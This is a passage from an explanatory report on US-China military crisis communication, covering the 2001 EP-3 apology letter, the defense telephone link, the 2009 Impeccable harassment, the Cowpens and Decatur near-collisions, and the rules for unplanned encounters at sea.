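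Tang's memoir shows why the ministry preferred this. He told Prueher that the collision was a political and diplomatic matter and that it was an error to treat it as a technical one. Naval officers would have discussed speeds, distances and flight paths, and Prueher believed that the Chinese side knew it would lose that argument in public. The ministry wanted to talk about the reconnaissance flights themselves. But Tang also made a safety argument on the day he accepted the letter, telling Prueher that the EP-3 had violated a May 2000 understanding between the two countries on avoiding danger at sea.

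### The letter of the two sorries

Prueher and Zhou spent the first two days arguing about whose fault the collision was. Prueher then asked Ken Lieberthal, a China scholar who had worked in Clinton's White House and happened to be in Beijing, to come to the embassy. Lieberthal told him the Chinese would never admit fault, and he might solve the problem if he could get past that. Prueher asked Powell for permission to stop discussing fault and just call the event a collision. Powell didn't like the idea but agreed.

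The remaining dispute was over the apology. Zhou and Prueher held eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April, and the Americans submitted six drafts of a letter. According to Tang, China wanted an apology for the collision, the loss of the pilot and the unauthorized landing, along with thanks for its treatment of the crew. By his account, the first draft only expressed concern about the pilot. The second offered regret to his family and friends but said that the United States could not apologize for an accident. The Americans said the third was final and had Bush's approval, but the ministry sent it back. The fourth set a deadline of 7 May for the return of the plane, which the Chinese found intolerable. The fifth, on the evening of 8 April, dropped the deadline and used the words "very sorry". The sixth made small changes.

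The final text, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), conveyed the "sincere regret" of Bush and Powell over the missing pilot and aircraft. Prueher asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He said he was also very sorry that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. His only comment on the collision was that the full picture was still unclear. He proposed a meeting on 18 April to discuss the causes, ways to avoid another collision and the return of the plane, and acknowledged that China intended to raise the reconnaissance flights at the meeting.

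Washington could therefore say that it had expressed sympathy for a death and regret about a missed radio call, and had accepted no blame. Powell had already said on television on 8 April that he was sorry Wang's widow had lost her husband, but that this was not an apology accepting responsibility. Beijing could say that the United States had apologized twice in writing. It had demanded *daoqian*, a plain apology, but after Tang had language experts review the text, his ministry translated "very sorry" as *qianyi*, which can mean either regret or apology. Tang calls the document a letter of apology. But Beijing never got an apology for the collision or a promise to end the flights.

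The signature was also ambiguous. Prueher remembers Powell saying they could tell people that "that stupid ambassador" had done it, not the president or the secretary. But Tang notes that Prueher also handed over a letter from Powell confirming that the ambassador was acting with Bush's authority. This let Washington distance Bush and Powell from the signature while assuring Beijing that Bush had authorized it.

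A draft could go up to the leadership and come back with objections, and either side could reject a version without breaking off contact. A telephone call could hardly have allowed this, because leaders on the phone have to respond to each other at once, through interpreters, and a Chinese leader would have had to do so before the party had settled its line. Powell's attempts to reach Qian show the difference most clearly. When Powell tried to telephone him, Qian, who was traveling with Jiang, was "not available". Powell wrote to him on 4 April, through the Chinese ambassador in Washington, and Qian replied within about two days. The reply still asked for an apology, but the Congressional Research Service treats Powell's letter as the apparent turning point.

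But the letter required a lot of discussion. Zhou negotiated in English, which was unusual, and Powell generally got Prueher a decision from Washington within about an hour. Prueher also suspected that the ministry was not passing his views upward, so he used two acquaintances with access to Jiang's circle, Dai Bingguo, a senior party official, and Liu Mingkang, the head of the Bank of China, whom he had cultivated over tea after arriving as ambassador. He called them the capillaries of the system, as opposed to its arteries, and admits he doesn't know whether they made a difference.

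Timing may have mattered as much as the wording in getting the crew released. Wilder thinks Jiang needed about a week of public mourning for Wang before he could let them go. China was also waiting to join the World Trade Organization and bidding for the 2008 Olympics, and Wilder took Jiang's departure for Latin America as a sign that he did not want a crisis. In Chile on 6 April, Jiang remarked that people who bump into each other in the street normally say "excuse me". Wilder's office told Bush that this meant Jiang could accept something short of a formal apology. Two days later the words "very sorry" were in the draft. Most of the drafting took place while Jiang was away. Johnson remembers the process nearly stopping when Jiang left and picking up when he returned, around 9 April, but Jiang was not due back until 17 April.

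### Getting the aircraft back

The crew flew out on a chartered airliner on the morning of 12 April. Getting the plane back took almost three more months, even though the two governments were now in regular contact. Prueher says Chinese officials had told him privately that the Americans could repair it and fly it out at the end of May. Then responsibility in Washington passed from Powell to Rumsfeld, whose envoy, in Prueher's telling, simply demanded it back. Tang instead points to the reconnaissance flights that the United States resumed without warning on 7 May. He thought that letting the EP-3 fly home after that would be like pretending nothing had happened. The Congressional Research Service supports Tang on the order of events, since the Chinese refusal followed the new flights, but the envoy's demand could also have soured the mood.

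On 29 May the embassy announced that technicians would take the plane apart. A chartered Russian cargo aircraft carried the pieces away in several trips, and the fuselage left Hainan on 3 July. China asked for about $1 million to cover its costs, including those of detaining the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which it called non-negotiable, and Beijing refused the money.

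## Was the 2008 defense telephone link used when a US Navy ship was surrounded in 2009?

Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, did not use the defense telephone link when five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, a US Navy surveillance ship, in the South China Sea on 8 March 2009. The link was then about a year old. When a reporter asked about it ten days later, Gates replied, "I did not use it," and gave no reason, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates From the Pentagon* (2009). A former Pentagon adviser remembers a call that nobody answered, but she may have meant a different line.

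### Five years of asking

Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador to China during the EP-3 crisis of April 2001, had wanted a line to the PLA years earlier. In December 1997, when he was the American commander in the Pacific, a Chinese naval officer asked what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history written for Congress, quotes his reply: "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." By the EP-3 crisis he had numbers to call, but they did not help him.

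After that the Pentagon tried to get a permanent line. The two sides' staff discussed one in 2003, and Under Secretary of Defense Douglas Feith formally proposed it in February 2004. Beijing agreed that year to a direct line between the American secretary of state and the Chinese foreign minister, according to *US Presses China To Install Military-To-Military Crisis Hotline* (2005), a report by the news agency AFP. But when the Pentagon raised the military line again in April 2005, the Chinese delegation said it was "still under consideration". A senior American defense official told AFP that the existing contacts worked for routine business but that nobody could activate them at five minutes' notice on a weekend. He suspected that a hotline conflicted with procedures inside the Chinese military and government.

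Two incidents then gave the Americans more reason to ask for the line. In October 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced within five miles of the carrier *Kitty Hawk* near Okinawa, and in January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. When General Peter Pace, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited Beijing that March, his hosts showed interest in the line. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, predicted at the time that the line would contribute little because the two defense establishments respond to emergencies so differently.

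In June 2007 a Chinese general told a conference in Singapore that the PLA would discuss a defense telephone link, and in September Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao discussed it in Sydney. Patterson credits Bush with raising it. The Washington Times (2007) describes it as Hu's offer and reports that the Chinese military had refused the link for several years. If the Washington Times is right, the PLA accepted the link because its political leaders had. The Pentagon then had to postpone the talks to settle the details because Beijing did not confirm the dates in time.

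Defense Minister Cao Gangchuan announced the agreement on the link when Gates visited Beijing in November, and said the two countries' leaders had already approved it in principle, according to a transcript from the USC U.S.-China Institute. Later that month China refused to let American minesweepers in distress enter Hong Kong. It also turned away the *Kitty Hawk*, whose crew had planned to spend Thanksgiving there with their families. David Sedney, who negotiated the link, said the Chinese never adequately explained the refusals. He thought the line would have been useful in that year's tensions, according to AFP's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline* (2008). But American officials had plenty of other ways to ask about Hong Kong, and did ask, so it is hard to see why a telephone would have produced a better answer.

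Sedney signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. It set up China's first direct military telephone link with any country, while the United States, as Baker notes, already had more than 40. Sedney could not say what the two sides would use the link for, calling that "something we will have to develop with the Chinese".

The first call, a test on 10 April, lasted about half an hour, according to AFP's *US And Chinese Defense Chiefs Open Hotline* (2008). The two governments described it differently. In the Pentagon's account, the new minister, Liang Guanglie, thanked Gates for American aid after a winter storm. In China Daily's *US, Chinese defense chiefs talk* (2008), Liang also repeated China's main complaint, urging the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan and to cut its military ties with the island.

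In May, after an earthquake in Sichuan, Admiral Timothy Keating, the American commander in the Pacific, used the link to talk to Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, about two US Air Force transport planes bringing relief supplies. Garamone (2008), in *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*, counts this as the link's first operational use. The call is an exception to Sedney's complaint that the Chinese were "very reluctant" to use the link for anything of substance, but both sides wanted the planes to land and the call embarrassed neither of them.

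In October 2008 the PLA suspended military exchanges over a $6.5 billion American arms package for Taiwan. It lifted the ban the following February even though the package had not been canceled, according to The Washington Times' *China blinks* (2009). Defense officials from both countries met in Beijing at the end of that month. About a week later, Chinese ships and aircraft began harassing US Navy surveillance ships.

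### Trawlers, fire hoses and a towed sonar

The *Impeccable* tows a long string of sonar equipment to detect submarines, and has a largely civilian crew and no heavy weapons. On 8 March it was about 75 miles from the naval base at Yulin, on Hainan, where China was expanding its submarine force. Kristensen (2009), in *US-Chinese Anti-Submarine Cat and Mouse Game in South China Sea*, saw the confrontation as part of a wider contest between the two countries' submarines and the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

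The Pentagon's statement of 9 March, which Fox News printed in full, describes several days of escalation. On 4 March a Chinese fisheries patrol vessel shone a powerful spotlight on the *Impeccable*'s sister ship, the *Victorious*, in the Yellow Sea, then crossed its bow in the dark. On 5 March a Chinese patrol plane flew past the *Victorious* 12 times. The same day, a Chinese frigate crossed the *Impeccable*'s bow at about 100 yards, and a plane made 11 low passes over the ship. On 7 March a Chinese navy intelligence ship radioed that the *Impeccable*'s operations were illegal and that it should leave or "suffer the consequences".

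On Sunday 8 March the intelligence ship returned with a fisheries patrol vessel, a State Oceanic Administration vessel and two fishing trawlers. The trawlers came within 50 feet of the *Impeccable*, their crews waving Chinese flags. When the Americans turned a fire hose on one trawler, its crew stripped to their underwear and came within 25 feet. The *Impeccable*'s master then radioed that the ship was leaving and asked for a safe path out, but the two trawlers stopped directly in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. The Chinese crews dropped pieces of wood in its way. One trawler tried to run over the towed sonar, and a man on board tried to snag it with a pole.

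The crews talked to each other, but that did not stop the trawlers, which were acting on instructions. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the regional chief of China's fisheries enforcement agency directed the operation, and the three government vessels watched while the trawlers carried out the dangerous maneuvers. That agency belonged to the agriculture ministry. The defense minister, at the other end of the telephone link, commanded none of the five vessels. Kan points to signs that the PLA coordinated with the civilian agencies, and one of its own ships was there, so the PLA could probably have intervened. But a caller would have had to go through the defense ministry to reach anyone who could order the trawlers away.

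### Who talked to whom

| Date (2009) | From and to | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Chinese intelligence ship to the *Impeccable* | Ship's radio | The ship stays |
| 8 March | The *Impeccable* to the Chinese vessels | Ship's radio | Trawlers block its way out |
| 8–9 March | An American office to the Chinese military | Telephone, line not identified | Unanswered; officials talk some 24 hours later |
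| By 9 March | US embassy to China's foreign ministry | Protest | China publicly rejects the American account on 10 March |
| By 9 March | Pentagon to the Chinese embassy | Protest | No reply made public |
| By 11 March | Defense attachés in both capitals | Conversations | Continuing |
| Same week | Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi | Meeting in Washington | Both play down the tension |

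Kristen Gunness, who later co-wrote the history of the 1995–96 crisis, described the unanswered call to the Associated Press and said military officials from the two sides spoke about a day later. She does not say the call was made on the defense telephone link, though readers would naturally assume so because the story, as carried by Fortune, quotes her shortly after describing the link. In 2009 she directed the Navy Asia Pacific Advisory Group, a post on the Navy staff, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Someone in that job could just as well have been describing an ordinary call to the PLA Navy or to the Chinese ministry's foreign affairs office.

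Gates's answer does not settle the question either, because he spoke only for himself and another official could have tried the link. Kan cites that answer and treats the confrontation as a case in which the link went unused. Gunness's colleagues most likely called a different number, but the evidence is limited.

The embassy may have been quicker than the military. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* on Monday 9 March 2009, the spokesman said that the embassy had protested "over the weekend", which in Washington ended at noon on Monday Beijing time. If the confrontation took place in daylight and the spokesman was being exact, first contact came within about 30 hours, and perhaps much sooner. Beijing took 12 hours to receive Prueher in 2001, but it was holding 24 Americans then and none in 2009.

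Garamone (2009) reported in *Discussions Aim to Resolve U.S. Ship Incident* that attachés were talking in both capitals by Wednesday. The Pentagon's press secretary still wanted face-to-face talks "to find out what was going on here". Yang's visit happened to provide them at a higher level. Beijing had announced it on 7 March, the day before the confrontation, much as Liu Huaqiu's 1996 dinner was already scheduled when the missiles were launched. Dennis Blair, the Pacific commander in 2001 and now director of national intelligence, called the incident the "most serious" military dispute with China since the EP-3. Clinton and Yang talked instead about how to prevent another incident, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2009).

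The two governments kept arguing about the facts in public. *The True “Lies” of the Impeccable Incident* (Odom, 2010) collects their statements. China's foreign ministry called the American account "flatly inaccurate" and declined to give its own. The defense ministry called the Chinese ships' conduct normal law enforcement, though the ships included fishing trawlers. On 20 March the US Navy released photographs and video from the *Impeccable*. Four days later a Chinese spokesman, asked about the attack on the sonar, said the American remarks were "sheer lies". Odom is a Navy lawyer arguing his own side's case, but he also found pictures online, apparently taken from the Chinese vessels, that match the American ones.

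On 25 March, the Pentagon still did not know why the harassment had happened. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Background Briefing* (2009), a reporter asked a senior official whether it was strategy or a local action that Beijing had not approved. The official answered that there was a lot the Americans did not yet know about the motives. The link was supposed to help with such questions, and more than two weeks of contact through other channels had not answered this one.

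### How it ended

The *Impeccable* escaped the immediate danger by leaving. Within days the Navy sent a guided-missile destroyer, the *Chung-Hoon*, to escort it. When a reporter asked Gates on 18 March whether such escorts should become policy, he said he hoped the diplomatic exchanges since the incident would make warships unnecessary.

It is hard to say whether the destroyer or the diplomacy did more. Neither worked immediately, as Kan records further dangerous harassment of surveillance ships in May, but the harassment had died down by late June. A leaked U.S. Embassy Beijing cable, *2009 U.S.-China Defense Consultative Talks (DC)* (2009), reports that at defense talks in Beijing on 23 June, a Pentagon official noted that no Chinese fishing vessels had harassed American survey ships in recent weeks and took this as proof that the two sides could work through such problems. The Pentagon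 told Congress in August 2010 that it had seen no resurgence.

### Whose permission does a surveillance ship need?

Under the law of the sea, a country's territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast. The country controls fishing and other resources in the zone, but ships of all countries may sail there. The *Impeccable* was well inside China's zone but well outside its territorial waters. Beijing said the ship had broken international and Chinese law by operating there without permission. The Pentagon said coastal states have no right to regulate foreign military activities in the zone.

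The law gives a coastal state a say over scientific research in its zone, so China's case would be stronger if the ship had been surveying the seabed. CSIS reports that the ship was believed to be mapping the waters around Yulin. Odom insists that it was on routine military surveillance and was not surveying.

At the June talks, Rear Admiral Yi Changzhi of the Chinese delegation added that loud American sonar was the main cause of ecological damage in China's zone, and cited a 2007 ruling by an American judge against its use off California. A coastal state may protect fish in its zone, so this argument also gave China a legal reason to send fisheries vessels. But Yi's main complaint was that American ships came almost daily and made China "feel insecure". Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's head of policy, answered that the operations were legal and would continue.

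The Americans wanted to treat safety separately from this dispute. Odom makes the same distinction in law, since the collision rules bind every ship regardless of who is right about the zone. The PLA would not separate them. Ma Xiaotian, the general who had talked to Keating about the earthquake flights, told Flournoy that safety measures mattered, but that reducing surveillance mattered equally because it would make incidents less likely. He also said that "not all" of the incidents were "designed" by China, which implies that some were. At a meeting under the maritime consultative agreement in October 2010, Chinese officers went further, saying that any risk came from the American operations and that another collision could therefore only be the Americans' fault.

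Observers disagreed about whether better rules would help. Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, thought an agreement like the 1972 US–Soviet one on incidents at sea could commit China's top leaders to avoiding collisions. Randall Schriver, a former State Department official, replied that the maritime agreement already provided the mechanism, and that China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement. The events of March 2009 fit Schriver's view better. The trawler crews knew what the *Impeccable* was doing, and an explanation by telephone would not have changed their purpose.

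Gates did not think China was trying to push the US Navy's Seventh Fleet out of the area, but Kan describes an assessment that the PLA was trying to keep American forces farther from China's coast. Beijing's legal argument has since been weakened by the PLA Navy's own practice. In 2012 its ships operated in the American exclusive economic zones around Hawaii and Guam without asking permission.

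## What do crews say to each other when warships nearly collide?

Crews of ships on a collision course talk by bridge-to-bridge radio because they have no time to wait for a minister. At 20 knots a warship covers 500 yards in about 45 seconds, whereas the two defense ministries allow a full day for a reply to a proposed call. In 2009 the *Impeccable*'s master used bridge-to-bridge radio to ask the Chinese vessels for a safe path out.

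There is enough evidence to reconstruct two later encounters. In December 2013 a Chinese ship cut in front of the American cruiser *Cowpens* near China's first aircraft carrier, and in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer did the same to the American destroyer *Decatur* near a reef in the Spratly Islands. The crews were in radio contact both times. Between these two incidents, the navies agreed on rules for such encounters.

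### Radio, whistles and English

An officer calls a nearby ship on VHF radio at 156.8 MHz, a channel that ships of all kinds monitor. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) lists that frequency, along with 2182 kHz on the HF band. A ship and an aircraft make first contact on 121.5 or 243.0 MHz, then move to a separate working frequency. The list is for Europe, but 156.8 and 121.5 MHz are international calling and distress frequencies, so they work the same way in the South China Sea. Crews without a common language can use the International Code of Signals of 1965, which has short codes with fixed meanings that can be sent by flag, lamp or voice.

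The two captains can talk directly by radio, without going through a staff office, and anyone in range can listen. Breaking Defense describes a case in which it helped that others could listen. The crew of a Chinese commercial vessel was harassing the American destroyer *Spruance* in the South China Sea and sending abusive messages in Chinese and English. A Chinese warship's crew overheard the messages, put their ship between the two vessels, and stayed until the harassment stopped.

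According to the South China Morning Post's *China's military deploys English skills during tense maritime encounters*, Chinese captains rarely used to speak when they met American ships, because they lacked English and experience. The carrier *Liaoning* now has a radio unit trained for these exchanges, and its officers are more confident. They use their English to warn off ships and aircraft, so speaking it better makes their threats clearer as well as their explanations.

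Some orders to leave are worded politely. In May 2015 a Chinese operator on Fiery Cross Reef, where China had built an artificial island, told an American P-8 patrol plane that it was approaching a "military alert zone" and should leave at once. The operator added "Please go away" and said this was to avoid misunderstanding, according to The Diplomat's *New Video Shows Moment of Near Collision Between US and Chinese Warship* (2018).

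### The *Cowpens* and the *Liaoning*, December 2013

On 5 December 2013 the *Cowpens* was shadowing the *Liaoning*, then China's only aircraft carrier, as it trained in the South China Sea. China had tried to keep other ships away. According to Zhuang's *Carrier commander spoke to US ship captain after near collision*, a source quoted by the Global Times said that the Chinese Maritime Safety Administration had closed the exercise area for a month from 3 December. *Crashback* (2017), a book by the journalist Michael Fabey on the rivalry between the two navies, instead describes a moving "safety zone" of 45 kilometers around the carrier. Fabey writes that the American captain, Greg Gombert, had orders to ignore the zone and get within three miles of the carrier, though no closer than one, and to be firm but "cordial and respectful" on the radio.

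The crews were talking before there was any danger. Someone on the carrier told the *Cowpens* to leave, the Americans replied that they were acting legally, and the exchange continued until two amphibious ships from the carrier's escort approached. According to the Global Times, one of the ships sounded a warning whistle, the Americans ignored it, and the Chinese ships sailed into the cruiser's path to stop it. One cut across the cruiser's bow while a voice on the radio repeated "Leave the area!" Gombert ordered the engines into emergency full reverse.

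Accounts differ on how close the ships came. Pentagon spokesman Colonel Steve Warren put the distance at 500 yards, Stars and Stripes reported in *DOD downplays South China Sea incident involving USS Cowpens and Chinese warship* (2013). Fabey writes that the *Cowpens* traveled another 1,200 feet and stopped only 100 yards short. Both figures could be right if the ships were 500 yards apart when the Chinese ship cut in, since 1,200 feet is 400 yards.

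Admiral Jonathan Greenert, head of the US Navy, said the following year that once the *Cowpens* had halted, the *Liaoning*'s commander radioed to ask "what's going on over there", and the conversation between the two captains calmed things down. The commander, Zhang Zheng, had visited the Pentagon with a Chinese naval delegation in the September before the encounter, and Warren credited the peaceful ending to the relationships the two militaries had been building. An American official told The Maritime Executive, in *U.S., Chinese Warships Narrowly Avoid Collision in South China Sea*, that the ships "eventually" made effective radio contact and then both maneuvered to pass safely. Fabey describes a less mutual ending, in which Gombert turned the cruiser around and left, with one of the smaller Chinese ships following.

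No one in Washington or Beijing had a part in this. Warren said the PLA did not contact the Pentagon during the incident, and he knew of no contact between the two afterwards. The State Department did raise it "at a high level" with the Chinese government, according to Stars and Stripes' *Chinese warship nearly collided with USS Cowpens*, but Pacific Fleet said nothing in public until the evening of 12 December, a week later. Warren did not consider it a "crisis-level incident". On 18 December China's defense ministry confirmed the encounter and said that its ship had been on a normal patrol and had handled the situation properly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China's near miss with US ship the start of a new pattern?*

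American officials disagreed about the motive. One told Stars and Stripes that the Chinese captain was trying to "impede and harass" the *Cowpens*. Admiral Samuel Locklear, the American commander in the Pacific, blamed inexperience among the crews of China's smaller ships, according to gCaptain's *Chinese Inexperience a Factor in Warships' Near Miss, Says U.S. Admiral*. Inexperience may explain why the ship passed so close, but the Global Times source said the two ships had gone there to investigate and then blocked the cruiser on purpose.

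### What the two navies agreed in 2014 and 2015

On 22 April 2014, less than five months after the encounter, the 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) dates the first proposal, from New Zealand, to 1994. China was the only member to reject the code at the previous meeting, in 2012, according to *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014).

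Zhou, a fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, lists the code's main provisions. Ships should keep a safe speed and distance and stay clear of vessels in formation. They should not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at each other. The code also includes a basic communication plan and maneuvering instructions. If it had been in force in December 2013, both captains' conduct would have been open to question, because the Chinese ship did not keep a safe distance and the *Cowpens* had orders to approach a carrier group.

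The Western Pacific Naval Symposium's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014) is, by its own text, not legally binding, so it applies only to navies that choose to follow it. Le Mière describes it as covering meetings beyond territorial waters, while *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* calls its geographical scope unclear. The same article notes that the code covers only naval ships and aircraft, although most incidents in those seas involve civilian law enforcement. Greenert urged the Chinese agency that ran the coast guard to adopt the code too. When Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised in 2015 to develop similar measures for coast guards, China's position was that the existing rules did not cover its own, according to *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*. Four of the five vessels around the *Impeccable*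 would therefore have fallen outside the code.

The rules of behavior are the bilateral counterpart. China had long opposed such an agreement because it implied that the two countries were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been, according to a news summary by PACOM, the American command in the Pacific. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) traces the idea to a conversation between Obama and Xi in June 2013, before the *Cowpens* encounter. On 19 August 2014, a Chinese J-11 fighter flew under and alongside an American P-8 east of Hainan, then rolled over it, passing within 45 feet. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident gave Washington the urgency to finish the negotiations.

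The United States and China signed their two understandings, on the rules of behavior and on notification of major military activities, in November 2014. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), a supplement to the rules, says they were signed on 10 November and announced by the two presidents on 12 November. The National Interest also puts the signing of both in early November. One article from 2026 wrongly dates them to May 2014.

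The rules of behavior mostly restate the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation and CUES, all of which both countries had already accepted. But they apply everywhere at sea, including in territorial waters, so their scope is wider than that of CUES as Le Mière describes it. The 2015 supplement added rules for aircraft, under which pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", as quoted in Macau Daily Times.

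The two sides should follow the rules for aircraft "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a phrase that The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) highlights. If a pilot's mission is to drive the other aircraft away, it conflicts with the rules, and this wording favors the mission. According to the Lowy Institute, the two air forces also had no plans to practice the rules together.

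None of these texts settles whether American ships and planes may operate where China objects to them. For that reason, China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted that the rules would probably not prevent some future incidents. The original text of the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) would not have required China to tell Washington about the *Liaoning*'s voyage or the United States to announce the *Cowpens*'s, because its two annexes deal with strategy papers and inviting observers to exercises.

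### The *Decatur* at Gaven Reef, September 2018

On the morning of 30 September 2018, the *Decatur* sailed within 12 nautical miles of Gaven Reef, which China occupies. The US Navy had been patrolling near China's artificial islands since October 2015 to assert its right to sail there. The day before, Washington had announced a possible sale of aircraft parts to Taiwan. The War Zone's *Chinese Warship Passed Dangerously Close To American Destroyer* reports that Beijing had also canceled a planned meeting with American defense officials, including Defense Secretary James Mattis.

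At about 8:30 a Chinese destroyer, which The Diplomat identifies as the *Lanzhou*, closed in on the *Decatur*. The Chinese crew radioed, in imperfect English, that the Americans were on a "dangerous course" and would "suffer consequences" if they did not change it. The *Decatur*'s crew answered, "We are conducting innocent passage." Innocent passage is the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial waters as long as it does not threaten that country. Power and Wong quote the exchange in *Exclusive details and footage emerge of near collision between warships in South China Sea*, from a timeline they obtained from Britain's Ministry of Defence through a freedom of information request.

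The Pacific Fleet said the Chinese ship then came within 45 yards of the *Decatur*'s bow, and the American ship turned away to avoid a collision (Navy Times, *US Pacific Fleet says Chinese destroyer came dangerously close to Navy ship*, 2018). At 20 knots, a ship covers that distance in four seconds. The British ministry also released video of the Chinese destroyer turning to starboard ahead of the American one. The Diplomat concluded that the *Decatur* had probably held a steady course while the *Lanzhou* tried to force it off.

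Pacific Fleet called the maneuver "unsafe and unprofessional". China's defense ministry said the American ship had entered Chinese waters and that the Chinese destroyer had acted quickly and lawfully to check it and warn it to leave.

| | *Cowpens*, 2013 | *Decatur*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 500 yards (Pentagon) or 100 yards (Fabey) | 45 yards |
| Chinese message beforehand | Leave the area | Change course or "suffer consequences" |
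| American reply | Our operation is legal | We are conducting innocent passage |
| Chinese maneuver | Cuts across the bow | Cuts across the bow |
| American maneuver | Emergency stop | Turns away |
| Calming talk afterwards | Yes, between the captains | None reported |

### Did the crews misunderstand each other?

Poor communication does not seem to have caused these near-collisions. The *Decatur* came closer to a collision in 2018 than the *Cowpens* had, even though the two navies by then had a common code, bilateral rules and several years of practice on the radio. The Diplomat notes that crews near the artificial islands had usually been professional with each other since October 2015, and occasionally cordial. The *Decatur*'s near-collision came straight after an exchange that neither crew is likely to have misunderstood.

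If the problem had been a misunderstanding, an explanation might have changed what the Chinese ships did. The Americans explained themselves in both cases, and both times the Chinese ship blocked them anyway. The Chinese crews wanted the Americans to stop, not to explain what they were doing, and their maneuvers matched their words.

The conversation between the captains in 2013 is the best evidence that the radio helped, but it came after Gombert had stopped. By then the Chinese ships had achieved what the Global Times source said they were trying to do. Zhang's question may mean that he did not know what his escort was doing, in which case the radio cleared up some confusion. But the demands to leave had come from his own ship, so it is more likely that he knew roughly what was happening and was glad to end it. The talk probably helped both ships move apart safely, but it did not persuade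 the Chinese side to let the *Cowpens* continue.

The case for deliberate coercion is stronger for the *Decatur*, though not conclusive. Bill Hayton of Chatham House, a British think tank, told Power and Wong that the Chinese may have decided to "raise the level of antagonism", and the canceled meeting with Mattis fits that reading. The *Lanzhou*'s captain could also have gone further than Beijing intended. The defense ministry's later approval doesn't help decide between these explanations, since it had also defended the Chinese ship in the *Cowpens* case. A Chinese navy ship had used almost the same words to the *Impeccable* in 2009, though The Diplomat calls the threat to the *Decatur* the strongest publicly known warning from a Chinese warship to an American one since the patrols began in 2015.

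Three years earlier, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution had said that CUES could prevent accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains but would not remove the danger as a whole, according to Marine Link. The same report noted doubts about whether the rules applied in waters that only one side regarded as international. The waters around Gaven Reef fit that description, and a captain who believed the *Decatur* was trespassing there would see ordering it out as law enforcement.

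The code works without trouble when neither captain wants a confrontation. The crews of the American *Fort Worth* and the Chinese *Hengshui* met in the South China Sea during routine operations and used the encounter to practice it, according to PACOM. Meetings like that rarely make the news, so the published cases make exchanges between crews seem more hostile than they usually are. Agreed radio phrases can correct a mistake about another ship's intentions, but they can't do much when the other captain is trying to make you turn.

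### What happens to a complaint

Under the rules of behavior, either side can raise a dangerous encounter at the meetings held under the maritime consultative agreement, where officers can compare accounts and discuss how to avoid a repeat. According to the Lowy Institute, those meetings were moribund until Xi came to power in late 2012, and the rules revived them. But the National Interest points out that neither the rules nor the agreement has any means of enforcement, and asks whether one side would tell the other that it had disciplined a captain.

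Outsiders can hardly check whether the rules work, because under the 2014 understandings the two sides keep their assessments confidential, and neither may show them to a third party without the other's written permission. AMTI's *In Confidence*, by Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser, therefore proposed judging the rules by what becomes public. If they worked, the public would hear little, and a repeat of the *Cowpens* or P-8 incident would mean that they were not working as intended. By that standard the rules failed in the *Decatur* encounter, although one bad meeting in four years could also be a fairly good record. Judging that would require knowing how many meetings were uneventful as well as how many were risky.

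At a working group in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, the officers reviewed how the two sides had carried out the rules since their 2025 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They did so again in Shanghai in November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) calls the exchange "candid, pragmatic and constructive". Neither Chinese account mentions a particular ship, aircraft or encounter, or reports whether either side admitted breaking a rule.

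The political setting was favorable, since Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on the second day of the Shanghai session. On the 2026 calendar, if a close call happened in early December, as the *Cowpens*'s did, the next regular meeting to discuss it would be almost six months away.

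## How did the US Navy get back the drone China seized in 2016?

On the afternoon of 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the crew trying to recover it watched from no more than 500 yards away. American officials asked for it back by radio, then through diplomatic and military channels. They probably did not use the defense telephone link. The same Chinese ship returned the drone less than five days after taking it.

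The drone was an ocean glider, about ten feet long, that follows a programmed route and records the water's temperature and saltiness and the speed of sound in it. It cost about $150,000 and used largely off-the-shelf technology, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *US Navy says China seized underwater glider collecting scientific data*. The US Navy had about 130 similar vehicles, according to Lawfare's *Water Wars*. The data they collect are unclassified but useful for sonar.

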